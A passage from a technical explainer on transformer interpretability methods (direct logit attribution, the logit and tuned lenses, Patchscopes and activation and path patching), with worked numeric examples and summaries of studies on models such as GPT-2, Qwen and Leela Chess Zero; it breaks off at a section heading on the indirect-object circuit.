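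The MLP writes the longest of the four vectors but scores 0, because 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0. Its output is perpendicular to the answer direction, so its length doesn't affect the choice between the two answers.

Before head C writes, the total is 1 and the right answer scores higher than the wrong one. Head C lowers the total to −1, so the wrong answer now scores higher. The outputs of heads A and C cancel exactly, so the final stream would be the same if neither had written anything. A ranking of the table's scores by size would still put both heads at the top.

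### Why σ must stay fixed, and why a difference works better than a logit

The scores add up exactly only because the researcher holds σ at its value in the run under study, so they don't account for how σ would change if a component's output were missing.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, normalised again and recorded the change in the logit as the head's direct effect. In the earlier example, the head's share before division is 6, the rest of the stream adds 2 and σ is 4, so the head's score is 1.5. If removing the head's output lowers σ to 3, the rest of the stream yields 2/3 instead of 2/4. The logit difference then drops from 2 to 0.67, so the direct effect is 1.33.

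The gap was much wider in GPT-2 small. Across 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average discrepancy between a head's score and its direct effect was 49 percent of the average direct effect. Baroni and colleagues then fine-tuned a version of the model in which a constant replaces σ. Its predictions were slightly worse, but the discrepancy was zero.

The 49 percent applies to the correct token's logit, and single logits are especially sensitive to changes in σ. In the example, the change rescaled the rest of the stream's contribution from 0.5 to 0.67. If the rest of the stream had contributed −30 to a single logit, the same change would have made that contribution −40. Other logits near −30 would have moved about as far, so most of that shift would not have affected which token scored highest.

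Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran into this problem when removing components from GPT-2. The target token's raw logit tended to move in the opposite direction to what the scores predicted. In some models, the raw logit and the target's lead over its strongest competitor moved in opposite directions up to 45 percent of the time. Oskin therefore used the lead, a logit difference.

Some evidence also suggests that holding σ fixed distorts the size of the scores more than their pattern. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared MLP neurons' projections onto the unembedding with their direct effects including normalisation in GPT-2 small, and found that the results differed only in magnitude.

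Probabilities are also a poor choice, because each component's share would depend on the order in which the researcher counted the components. Suppose two components each raise Mary's logit lead over John by 3, starting from zero. Considering only these two names, the first one counted raises Mary's probability from 50 to 95 percent, and the second raises it from 95 to 99.8 percent. With logit differences, both components get 3 in either order.

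Treating σ as fixed hides the effect of one kind of component. The last MLP of GPT-2 Medium contains a few "confidence neurons" with large output weights that affect all logits almost equally, so their scores on a logit difference are close to zero. They work by changing σ, which makes the whole distribution sharper or flatter. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activation of each of three such neurons with its average, the original model's predictions changed measurably. The effect disappeared in the version of the model with a constant in place of σ.

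### Splitting further, into neurons and source tokens

Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector w_n, multiplied by its activation m_n, to the MLP's output, so its score is m_n (w_n · δ) / σ. The neurons' scores, plus the score of any bias, add up to the MLP's score. An MLP with a score of 0 may contain neurons with large positive and large negative scores that cancel.

A head's score splits in the same way among the positions it reads from. The score of source position j is

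a_ij (W_O W_V x_j · δ) / σ

The head puts 0.74 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.10 on the first "John". If the vector copied from "Mary" would contribute +4 at full weight and the one from "John" would contribute −4, the two positions score +2.96 and −0.40. These scores reflect both the attention weight and the direction of the copied vector, so they correct the main weakness of a heat map. Like attention weights, though, they apply to positions rather than to the words themselves.

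Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used source-position scores to find heads that retrieve information from long texts. They chose questions that require understanding a passage, such as naming a person ("Yuki") from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. In their illustration, one head puts 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but contributes almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while another puts only 0.08 there and contributes 1.3.

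They ranked heads by how much more each contributed from the relevant passage than from the rest of the text, then disabled the top 50. In Qwen3-8B this reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to zero. When they ranked heads the same way but by attention weight, disabling the top 50 reduced it only to 0.148. They compared the two rankings in six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Disabling the top heads by contribution, which takes the direction of each head's output into account, did more damage in three models and about the same in two. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling the top heads by attention weight did more damage once they disabled 20 or more.

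### Direct effect and total effect

Every score so far concerns a component's direct path to the readout. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes this out for a head with output a. Leaving normalisation aside,

logits = W_U a + W_U R(a)

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and R(a) stands for what the later blocks compute. The first term is the head's direct effect. A head can also change the answer through R, because later heads and MLPs read its output. The total effect of replacing a with another vector a′ is the change in both terms together, and direct logit attribution captures only the change in the first.

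In the two-dimensional example, a head's direct score can differ greatly from its total effect. Suppose head C reads head A's output and writes its negative. If head A's output is deleted, head C writes nothing either, and the total stays at −1. Head A's total effect is therefore zero, although its direct score is +2. If head C instead writes (−1, 0) whatever head A does, the table of scores is the same, but deleting head A lowers the total from −1 to −3.

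The MLP has a score of 0 but may still determine the answer. Suppose head C uses the MLP's vector to find the position it reads from, and writes nothing without it. Deleting the MLP then also removes head C's −2, and the total rises from −1 to +1.

Some components have a direct score of exactly zero because they write at positions other than the last. For example, a head that detects the repetition at the second "John" and writes its result there adds nothing to the final sum. But the name mover heads, which copy a name to the last position, may depend on that result to pick "Mary". In the elliptic-curve model, the heads' direct scores were small rather than zero, but those heads brought in all the information about the curve.

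Gao and Gao measured how much of one group of heads' effect reached the output directly. Their prompts contained example sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", followed by a new sentence for the model to label. In Qwen3-4B, changing an example sentence to one of the opposite class lowered the right label's lead by 1.80 nats on average. Copying only the outputs of twenty "reader" heads, which fetch the matching label from the examples, from the changed prompt into the original run reproduced 1.08 nats of that drop.

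They then repeated the copying while keeping the inputs to all heads and MLPs in the last six layers at their original values, so those layers could not react. The effect shrank to 0.39. About a third of the reader heads' effect therefore went straight to the logits, and the rest passed through later components. According to Gao and Gao, direct accounting assigns each part of the answer to the last component that wrote it, while patching assigns it to its source.

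The direct score is a different fraction of the total effect in different models, so no general correction factor can convert one into the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, keeping the late layers' inputs fixed did not reduce the reader heads' effect at all.

### Erasure in gelu-4l

Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components clear space in the stream by removing what earlier ones wrote. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) looked for this in gelu-4l, a model with four layers and a stream of width 512, and found a case where other heads cancel what one head writes.

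To measure how much of a vector b is present in another vector a, they used the projection ratio a · b / ‖b‖². The ratio is 1 if a contains b in full, 0 if the two are perpendicular, and −1 if a contains the exact negative of b. They took b to be the output of L0H2, a head in the first layer, and followed it through the residual stream on 300 training samples.

The ratio was about 1 from when L0H2 wrote its output until the end of the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of that block's eight heads consistently wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed a median of 90.7 percent of its output.

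The researchers also tested whether these six heads were reacting to L0H2 by subtracting L0H2's output from the input to the heads' value vectors and leaving everything else unchanged. The ratio after the block rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the heads reading L0H2's output.

Erasure makes the scores misleading both for the head whose output is erased and for the heads that erase it. Janiak and colleagues computed direct logit attribution for the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 text samples. L0H2's scores had a correlation of −0.70 with those of the erasing heads' response to it. On average, that response cancelled about 61 percent of L0H2's apparent contribution.

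The researchers then built four prompts on which L0H2 would appear to help. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model continues it with "bottom", which scores 1.07 higher than "top". L0H2 had a substantial score in favour of "bottom". When the researchers replaced L0H2's input with activations from 300 unrelated texts, its score hardly changed. The same replacement strongly affected the scores of four other high-scoring heads, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

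So L0H2 produced much the same output whatever the text was, and that output happened to point towards "bottom". The head can't have used the cupboard sentence to identify "bottom" as the right word. The evidence is convincing for L0H2, but it covers one head in one small model, and the researchers chose the four prompts to bring out the problem. They recommended testing prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push like this averages out, and adding activation patching to measure indirect effects.

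### Turning a ranking into a circuit

Selecting the highest-scoring components may not identify the circuit. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) tested a related procedure on a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points. An encoder reads the points, and a decoder writes the formula one symbol at a time. They wanted to know which encoder components the model needs to produce an operator such as "sin".

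The PATCHES method searches over sets of components. It replaces the activations of all components outside a candidate set and favours small sets that keep the model's accuracy. For "sin", using average activations as replacements, it found a circuit of 57 components that kept the right operator among the model's top three predictions every time.

For comparison, they replaced each component on its own and ranked the components by how much the logit changed. They then started with every component in the encoder replaced and restored the components in ranked order until the model met the same accuracy thresholds. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model needed almost all of the components to meet the thresholds. Circuits for "exp" and for other replacement values were also larger than those from PATCHES.

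The ranking that Van Breda and Acar call direct logit attribution measures the total effect of replacing one component at a time, not the projection onto δ. Encoder components don't write to the decoder's stream, so they have no direct path to the logits. Because replacing a component is a causal test, the experiment does not support the paper's conclusion that direct logit attribution finds correlations instead of causes. It does show that components with large individual effects need not work as a group.

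Oskin found the same weakness with actual direct scores. The model had GPT-2 small's architecture, and Oskin split it into 46,080 components, counting each MLP neuron and each of the 64 channels in every head separately. A search found small sets of components that could produce the model's prediction with all others at that position set to zero. The median set had eight components. Keeping the eight with the highest direct scores instead reproduced the prediction only 7 percent of the time. High-scoring components often depend on input from low-scoring ones and stop working without it.

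Any ranking also needs a cut-off. Van Breda and Acar used the same accuracy thresholds for both methods, but acknowledge that this choice is arbitrary and that other thresholds could give circuits of very different sizes.

The choice of denominator matters even more with direct scores. Oskin counted how many components it takes, starting from the highest score, to reach 90 percent of a prediction's total. The median was 53 when the total was the sum of all scores, positive and negative, 11,974 when it was the sum of the positive scores alone, and 23,971 when every score counted by its absolute size.

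The counts differ so widely because most of the scores cancel. In Oskin's model, the scores against the predicted token totalled about twenty times the net score, and those in its favour about twenty-one times. The top 53 components therefore reach 90 percent of the net score with about 4 percent of the positive scores. Oskin regards the cancelling remainder as general maintenance of the residual stream and supports the smaller count with removal tests. Even so, "53 components carry 90 percent of the prediction" is true only under one convention. Treating each head as a single component lowers the count to 24.

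### A cheap first pass

The main argument for direct logit attribution is that it takes little compute. Like other observational methods, it needs only one forward pass, which in GPT-2 small covers 36,864 neurons as well as the heads. Patching also catches indirect effects, but it needs a pass for each component. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that sends the answer's unembedding vector backwards through a linear approximation of the model. This estimates direct and indirect contributions together in one forward and one backward pass.

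Direct scores are also a reasonable guide to the effect of removing a component. In Oskin's model, a component's usual share of a prediction correlated at 0.60 with the drop in the target logit when it was deleted. The drop was about a third of a logit for components with a share below 5 percent and more than two logits for those above 15 percent. When Oskin removed several high-scoring components at once, the target logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their scores, because other components compensated.

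The errors are systematic, however, and favor late layers. Fewer components follow these layers, so more of their effect is direct. The later half of Oskin's model received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 highest-scoring components from the later half changed 32 percent of predictions, compared with 29 percent for the earlier half. A low score is therefore weak grounds for excluding an early component.

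Within these limits, the scores can suggest a precise hypothesis to test by intervention. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) did this with a model trained on Sudoku. One head attended mainly to digits in columns 4 to 6. Its direct scores suggested that it lowered the logits of digits already present in a column and raised those of missing ones. The researchers then replaced the head's output with its average. This removed 1.43 logits of suppression in the columns the head was thought to manage, compared with −0.17 in a control.

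Comparing scores across different answers can show whether a component always favours one answer or supports whichever answer the model is about to give. Agarwal, J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied models of 14 to 72 billion parameters that write a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation. They measured how much each MLP layer contributed to the difference between the two signs' logits. In Qwen-2.5-72B, two late layers pushed towards minus even when the model wrote plus. In Llama-3.3-70B, a late layer supported whichever sign the model was about to write. When the model wrote minus, these layers would have favoured minus in both models, so those cases alone would not have distinguished the two patterns.

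The scores were less useful for predicting which models an intervention could correct. Agarwal and colleagues subtracted a single direction associated with the sign from the residual stream. In Llama, this corrected 13 of 14 new errors in which the model wrongly wrote a minus sign during integration by parts. In Phi-4, the decision also appeared in the late layers, but the same intervention corrected almost no errors. About 15 of Phi-4's layers were writing the sign redundantly.

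## The logit lens: reading a provisional answer from the middle layers

Direct logit attribution splits up a finished answer. The logit lens shows which answer was ahead partway through the model. It takes the residual stream x_l after an intermediate layer l and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to it, as if layer l were the last:

lens_l = softmax(W_U norm(x_l))

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. One forward pass gives a provisional prediction for every layer and position. In GPT-2, these predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues recount in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023).

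GPT-2's blocks normalise only the copy of the stream that they read, so the final stream is x_l plus everything the later layers add. The lens leaves out those additions. Its reading after layer 8 is exactly what the model would output if every head and MLP in layers 9 to 12 wrote zeros.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, present the lens and direct logit attribution side by side. The lens reads the sum accumulated so far, while attribution reads a single addition to it. In the table for the earlier two-dimensional example, the scores are direct logit attributions and the running totals are lens readings. A lens applied after the MLP, just before head C reverses the lead, would show the right answer ahead by 1.

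The match is this close only because σ was 1 throughout. In a real model, the lens divides by the σ of the layer it reads, while attribution divides by the final σ. If later components write only vectors perpendicular to the answer direction but raise σ from 2 to 4, a lens reading of 2 shrinks to a final lead of 1, even though none of those components has a negative score.

### Answers that the final readout cannot decode

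A middle layer can hold the answer in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't convert into a logit difference. For example, with the same answer direction (2, −1), a middle layer might write (1, 2) when the answer is "Mary" and (−1, −2) when it is "John". Both vectors are perpendicular to the answer direction, so the lens shows a tie in both cases. A classifier trained on the stream would still distinguish the two cases every time, and a later MLP could use the difference to give the right name the higher logit.

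Something like this happens in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), a trained probe recovered the answer to a simple linear problem at layer 5, while the logit lens converged on it only around layer 8. The lens can fail more severely in language models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token itself. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21.

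"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" identifies several reasons the logit lens can be unreliable. The outputs of later layers are not zero on average, so a residual stream without them differs from what the readout normally receives. A few coordinates of the stream have very large values and are spread unevenly across layers. Even without those coordinates, the statistics of the stream drift from one layer to the next.

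The lens is also biased towards some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many positions and compared the result with the average of the model's own predictions. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits. If a token rises steadily in the lens's predictions from layer to layer in such a model, the cause may only be that this bias is shrinking.

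### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, puts a learned correction in front of the readout, with a separate matrix A_l and vector b_l for each layer:

tuned lens_l = softmax(W_U norm(A_l x_l + b_l))

The vector b_l represents what the later layers add on average, and the matrix A_l translates the layer's directions into those of the final layer. In the two-dimensional example, a matrix that turns (x, y) into (y, −x) would map (1, 2) onto (2, −1), and the tie would become a clear lead for "Mary". For GPT-2 small, each layer's correction has 590,592 numbers. Training adjusts only these numbers, not the model's weights, to bring the corrected prediction as close as possible to the model's final output, as measured by KL divergence. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

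The corrected readings were closer to the final output in every model family tested, and much less biased. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that a learned linear lens raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. It also made a completion visible six layers earlier. Whether an answer appears at layer 9 therefore depends on the lens used.

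A trained correction can, however, compute something that the model has not yet computed. Suppose a middle layer has recorded only that "John" is the repeated name. In the training text, a repeated name may often be a poor guess for the next word, so the correction can learn to lower its logit. The tuned lens would then rank "Mary" above "John" before any component of the model had done so. Training the correction to match the model's own output instead of the true next token stops it from learning facts that the model has not learned, but encourages it to anticipate later layers in this way.

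Belrose and colleagues checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They found the directions in the residual stream whose removal most changed the lens's prediction, then removed the same directions from the model during a run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This is good evidence that the lens doesn't rely on irrelevant features, but it could still be anticipating the model's answer, because the later layers may draw the same conclusion from the same features.

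Trained lenses may also hide cases where a model changes its answer between layers. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, point out that training penalises any disagreement between the lens's reading of a middle layer and the final output. If a middle layer favours the right answer but the model outputs a wrong one, training pushes the lens towards the wrong one. The untrained lens is safer for finding such cases, provided it can read the layer at all.

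Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes the Jacobian lens, which corrects the logit lens without being fitted to the model's output. It measures how small changes at layer l affect the final layer at the current and later positions, averages these effects over a thousand prompts, and uses the resulting matrix to translate layer l's activations into the final layer's representation. It may work less well than the plain logit lens on GPT-2. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a self-described beginner found it worse at ranking the model's own next token in all 11 layers tested of GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The test averaged over at most 150 text sequences, and the next token isn't the lens's main target, though the lens also did worse on later tokens. The post also warns that a lens can score well on such rankings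 just by predicting commas and other common tokens.

### Patchscopes

The methods so far send a hidden state (the stream's vector at one position and layer) straight to the readout. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model to decode it instead. The method runs the prompt under study and stores one of its hidden states. It then runs a second prompt, replaces the hidden state at a placeholder with the stored one, and lets the model continue. If the goal is to find out which token the hidden state stands for, the second prompt can be a list of repetitions such as "cat → cat; blue → blue; ?", with the question mark as the placeholder. The logit lens is the special case in which the stored hidden state goes directly into the last layer.

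In four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, the repetition prompt recovered the model's next token more often than either lens from layer 10 upwards. All the methods did badly in the first ten layers. The tuned lens in this comparison was trained to minimise the squared distance to the final layer's vector, whereas Belrose and colleagues trained theirs to match the output probabilities, so the original might do better than these results suggest.

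A second prompt can also elicit a description. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna 13B's vector at the last word produced "Country in the United Kingdom" at layers 1 and 2. At layer 5 it produced a title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and at layer 6 a description of Diana herself. The model seems to take in more of the name with each layer.

However, the layers that run after the insertion may supply some of this, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. If the stored vector held only the idea of a Prince of Wales's wife, the rest of the model could fill in "Diana" from its own knowledge. Nothing else from the original prompt can enter, so a success shows that the vector held enough for the remaining layers to produce the answer.

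The Patchscopes paper also compares its method with trained probes at extracting facts, for instance by inserting the vector for "United States" in place of x in "The largest city in x". Patchscopes did significantly better on six of twelve tasks and significantly worse on one. However, the scoring was more lenient for Patchscopes, which succeeded if insertion at any layer produced the right answer within the next 20 tokens, while the probe had to rank the answer first.

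### Shares of a probability

A row of lens readings gives a level at each layer, such as 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, and adding up levels makes no sense. Direct attribution scores do add up, but only in logits. When a researcher wants to know how much of a token's 90 percent probability came from each layer, neither gives the answer. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, fills this gap by defining a layer's share as the integral of the readout's gradient along a straight line from the previous layer's stream to its own. The integral of a gradient along a path equals the difference between the values at its ends, so the share reduces to

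share_l = p_l − p_(l−1)

where p_l is the lens's probability for the token at layer l. Summed over the layers, everything cancels except the final probability minus the starting one. Softmax and normalisation are both included, and there is nothing to train. Shares of a probability normally depend on the order in which a researcher counts the components, as the earlier example with two components showed. Here the layers fix the order.

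Nguyen's example is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answering "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi."

| Token | Up to layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| H | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.984 |
| anoi | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 | 1.000 |

Layer 14 briefly lowers the probability of "capital", which a single reading would not show. Layer 12 was the lowest layer chosen, so the 0.959 covers the first twelve layers together, and "capital" may have become readable well before then.

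The sum is exact, but its terms are lens readings, so it has the same faults. If layer 10 computes a token in a form that the readout can't decode until layer 15, the sum attributes the token to layer 15. The shares also leave out a layer's contributions through the blocks above it. Nguyen proposes testing whether removing the layers with large shares lowers the probability most, but has not yet run the test.

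### Answers longer than one token

The tokenizer splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi", so a lens at the end of the question can show only "H", which may also begin other names. A common convention is to score only the first content token, as *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does for open-ended questions. This works when the candidate answers start with different tokens.

A fuller method is to append the answer to the prompt, run the model again and multiply the lens's probabilities for the answer's tokens. After layer 15, the lens gives about 0.71 for "H" and, at the next position, about 0.41 for "anoi", so about 0.29 for the whole word. Because the second probability is computed with "H" in the input, it cannot show whether the model already represented "Hanoi" before it produced "H".

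Patchscopes can generate several tokens from one vector, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe a related method, Future Lens, designed to decode upcoming tokens in the same way. In longer outputs, later positions can still attend to the placeholder's own activations in the layers below the insertion, which may contaminate the description.

### Letter counting: encoded early, suppressed late?

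*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) used the lens to study why language models miscount letters. The study tested six models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, along with their instruction-tuned versions. A typical prompt was "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

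The models nevertheless held information about the count. Linear probes, tested on words they had not seen in training, recovered it from the word's last token with more than 80 percent accuracy in most layers, whether or not the model answered correctly. At the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, the probes' accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80 percent.

The researchers then took about 100 prompts that the model got wrong and applied the logit lens before and after each late block. At each point, they subtracted the probability of the right count from the probability of the model's final answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 4 points in the second-to-last MLP, 9 in the last layer's attention heads and 8 in its MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. The paper also reports about 30 percent for Qwen's last layer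 as a whole, but the layer's two parts add up to only 17 points, so the sizes are best taken as rough. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the right count and that late components suppress it.

That conclusion combines three claims: that the right count can be decoded, that the model had selected it before the last layers, and that later layers use it. The probes support the first claim well. They show that the count is available near the word, though less reliably at the position where the model needs it. Some of the failure may therefore come from information lost between those positions.

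The lens results are weaker evidence that the model had ever settled on the right count. A gap in probabilities can grow without the model suppressing the right answer. Suppose "1" has a probability of 0.02 and the correct "2" has 0.01 in a late layer, and their final probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3. The gap has grown from 0.01 to 0.2, but "2" is thirty times as likely as before, and its logit is slightly closer to that of "1". Low starting values are plausible because the lens's top token in middle layers is often an ordinary word instead of an answer option, as *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) notes for a different task. The choice of prompts also guarantees that the wrong answer is ahead at the end. The lens would show that the model changed its answer only if the right count led the other candidates at some layer and then lost the lead.

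Even a clear lead would be provisional. Belrose and colleagues define a prediction's depth as the number of layers after which the top token stops changing, and a researcher can know this number only after the run is over. *PatchLens* (2026) likewise notes that later layers may overwrite a token that the lens ranks first at layer 10. It adds that the model may rely on information that never appears as a top token.

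To test whether later layers use the count, Datta and colleagues used activation patching between prompts that differed in the word or the letter, and measured how far the original answer's lead returned. Patching attention had mild effects, mostly under 5 percent, scattered over many layers. One late head in Qwen2.5-3B had a consistently negative effect of 10 to 15 percent, so copying its output made the right answer less likely. This fits the idea of suppression, but the researchers kept only prompt pairs where the model favoured the right count on the original prompt, whereas the lens results came from prompts it got wrong. They did not test any fix. A more direct test would remove the late MLP's contribution on the failed prompts and check whether the model then gives the right count.

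Sandmann and colleagues have stronger evidence for an override in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program with a 15-layer transformer. They applied the lens to puzzles with one clearly winning move and found many where that move was the top choice at a middle layer but not in the final output. In 63.4 percent of these cases, the winning move was still ahead after the last attention block, so the switch happened in the last MLP.

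They also tested whether the network was using its calculation of future moves. They cut a single attention connection in puzzles where the right move ranked first at the second-to-last layer and patching had detected such a calculation. The move lost first place in 29.9 percent of them. Later layers had shown a growing preference for safe play, so the researchers shifted the network's activations against that preference, which recovered 71.7 percent of 8,648 lost solutions. The shift did more than undo the override. On a general set of puzzles, it also let the network solve 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved before.

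## Activation patching: testing a component by replacing its output

Activation patching overwrites a value during a run and measures the effect on the answer, whereas the logit lens and direct logit attribution leave the run unchanged. The replacement value usually comes from a run on a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect.

### Three runs and a score

Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave a drink to" at the end instead, so its right answer is "John". Both need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

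1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as a head's output, with the stored clean value. Everything downstream recomputes.

The logit differences from the three runs give a normalised score:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

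Suppose Mary's lead over John is +3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and +1 in the patched run. The score is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, so the head's clean output closes half the gap. A score of 0 means the patch left the lead unchanged, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean lead. Konda's patch effects for the elliptic-curve model are scores of this kind, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calls the normalised logit difference standard practice.

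Scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Some heads reduce the right answer's lead, and copying such a head's clean output into the corrupted run might lower the lead from −1 to −2, for a score of −0.25. A patch can score above 1 if it restores heads that increase the lead of "Mary" while a head that normally reduces it keeps its corrupted value. Scores also become erratic when the clean and corrupted leads are close together. If they are 3 and 2.8, a patch that moves the lead to 2.5 scores −1.5. Averaging the leads over many prompt pairs before dividing reduces this problem.

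A patch can get a positive score without restoring the right answer. If a patch broke the model so that both names had equal logits, the lead would rise from −1 to 0, for a score of 0.25. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) therefore recommends also checking the two logits separately, to see whether Mary's went up or John's went down.

### The corrupted prompt sets the question

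A patch can have an effect only if the activation differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that depend on which politician the prompt names, but not the components that make the answer a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

In the sentence about the store, the names appear in the order Mary, John, John. The table adapts Heimersheim and Nanda's list of ways to corrupt such a sentence.

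| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can find |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | Who gives the drink | Components that carry the recipient's name or its position |
| John, Mary, Mary | The two names trade places throughout | Components that carry the recipient's name, but not its position, which is still first |
| Mary, John, Alice | No name occurs twice | Components that detect or use the repetition |
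| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Every name | Nearly all components that take part |

A head that only detects that a name occurs twice would score about 0 with the first two corruptions but could score highly with the third. The claim that a head doesn't matter is therefore incomplete without the corrupted prompt used to test it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest small changes to the prompt to explore what each component tracks, and broad changes to confirm that a proposed circuit is complete.

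### From a whole position to a single head

The researcher also has to choose what to replace. One of the broadest options is the whole residual stream at one position and layer. With Mary, John, Mary as the corrupted names, the prompts are identical up to the second "John". No position can attend to later ones, so all earlier activations are the same in both runs and patching them has no effect. Before the first layer, patching the stream at the second "John" turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so the score is 1. After the last layer, only the stream at the final "to" determines the prediction, so patching it there also scores 1.

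These values follow from the set-up, so the only new information is where the effect moves from one position to the other. In GPT-2 small this happens around the eighth and ninth layers, so some component there must carry the relevant information to the last position. The patch doesn't show how far the computation has got by then. The model may already have marked "John" as a repeated name, or it may copy the name forward and compare it with the others later.

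Finer patches replace the output of one attention block, MLP or head, or only a head's query, key or value. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream, then narrowing down to these smaller components.

Some researchers patch several neighbouring layers at once, which can make a weak effect look strong. Zhang and Nanda patched windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLPs in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on factual prompts. The peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. A peak is therefore a joint effect of the whole window, and the layer in the middle may not be responsible for it.

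### Noising and denoising

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run is called denoising. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour. If noising a head lowers Mary's lead from 3 to 1, the formula again gives 0.5, which here means half the gap between the clean and corrupted leads remains.

A high denoising score is evidence that patching in the clean activation is enough to restore the answer on these prompts. It doesn't show that the patched component computed the answer alone. A late head's clean output already reflects the clean outputs of the earlier heads it read from, so patching it can restore the answer while those earlier heads stay corrupted. A large drop under noising is evidence that the clean behaviour requires the activation. Neither result implies the other, because one component's effect can depend on the state of another.

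Ablation resembles noising but doesn't use a second prompt. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts. Zero has no special meaning for most activations, and later layers may rely on the average being present. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the prompts, such as that a head outputs some name, and removes what varies. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer a corrupted prompt, which lets the researcher choose exactly what varies and is less likely to create activations that the model would never produce itself.

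### Path patching

Ordinary patching measures a component's total effect. Path patching changes only what one component sends to another. If noising head A lowers Mary's lead, path patching can therefore show whether A affects the logits directly or through a later head B.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the method. To test the connection from head A to the query of head B, the researcher:

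1. runs the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and stores both sets of activations;
2. runs the original prompt again, with A's output taken from the second prompt and every other head's output held at its original value;
3. records the query that B would compute in this run;
4. runs the original prompt once more with only B's query replaced by the recorded one, and measures the logit difference.

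Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any route from A to B through a third head. In the last run, only B's query is fixed, so the change spreads normally from B onwards.

If the receiver is the final residual stream instead of B's query, path patching measures A's direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute in step 2, so their direct effect, unlike direct logit attribution, includes routes from A through later MLPs. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises the method to arbitrary sets of paths.

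### How Wang and colleagues traced the circuit

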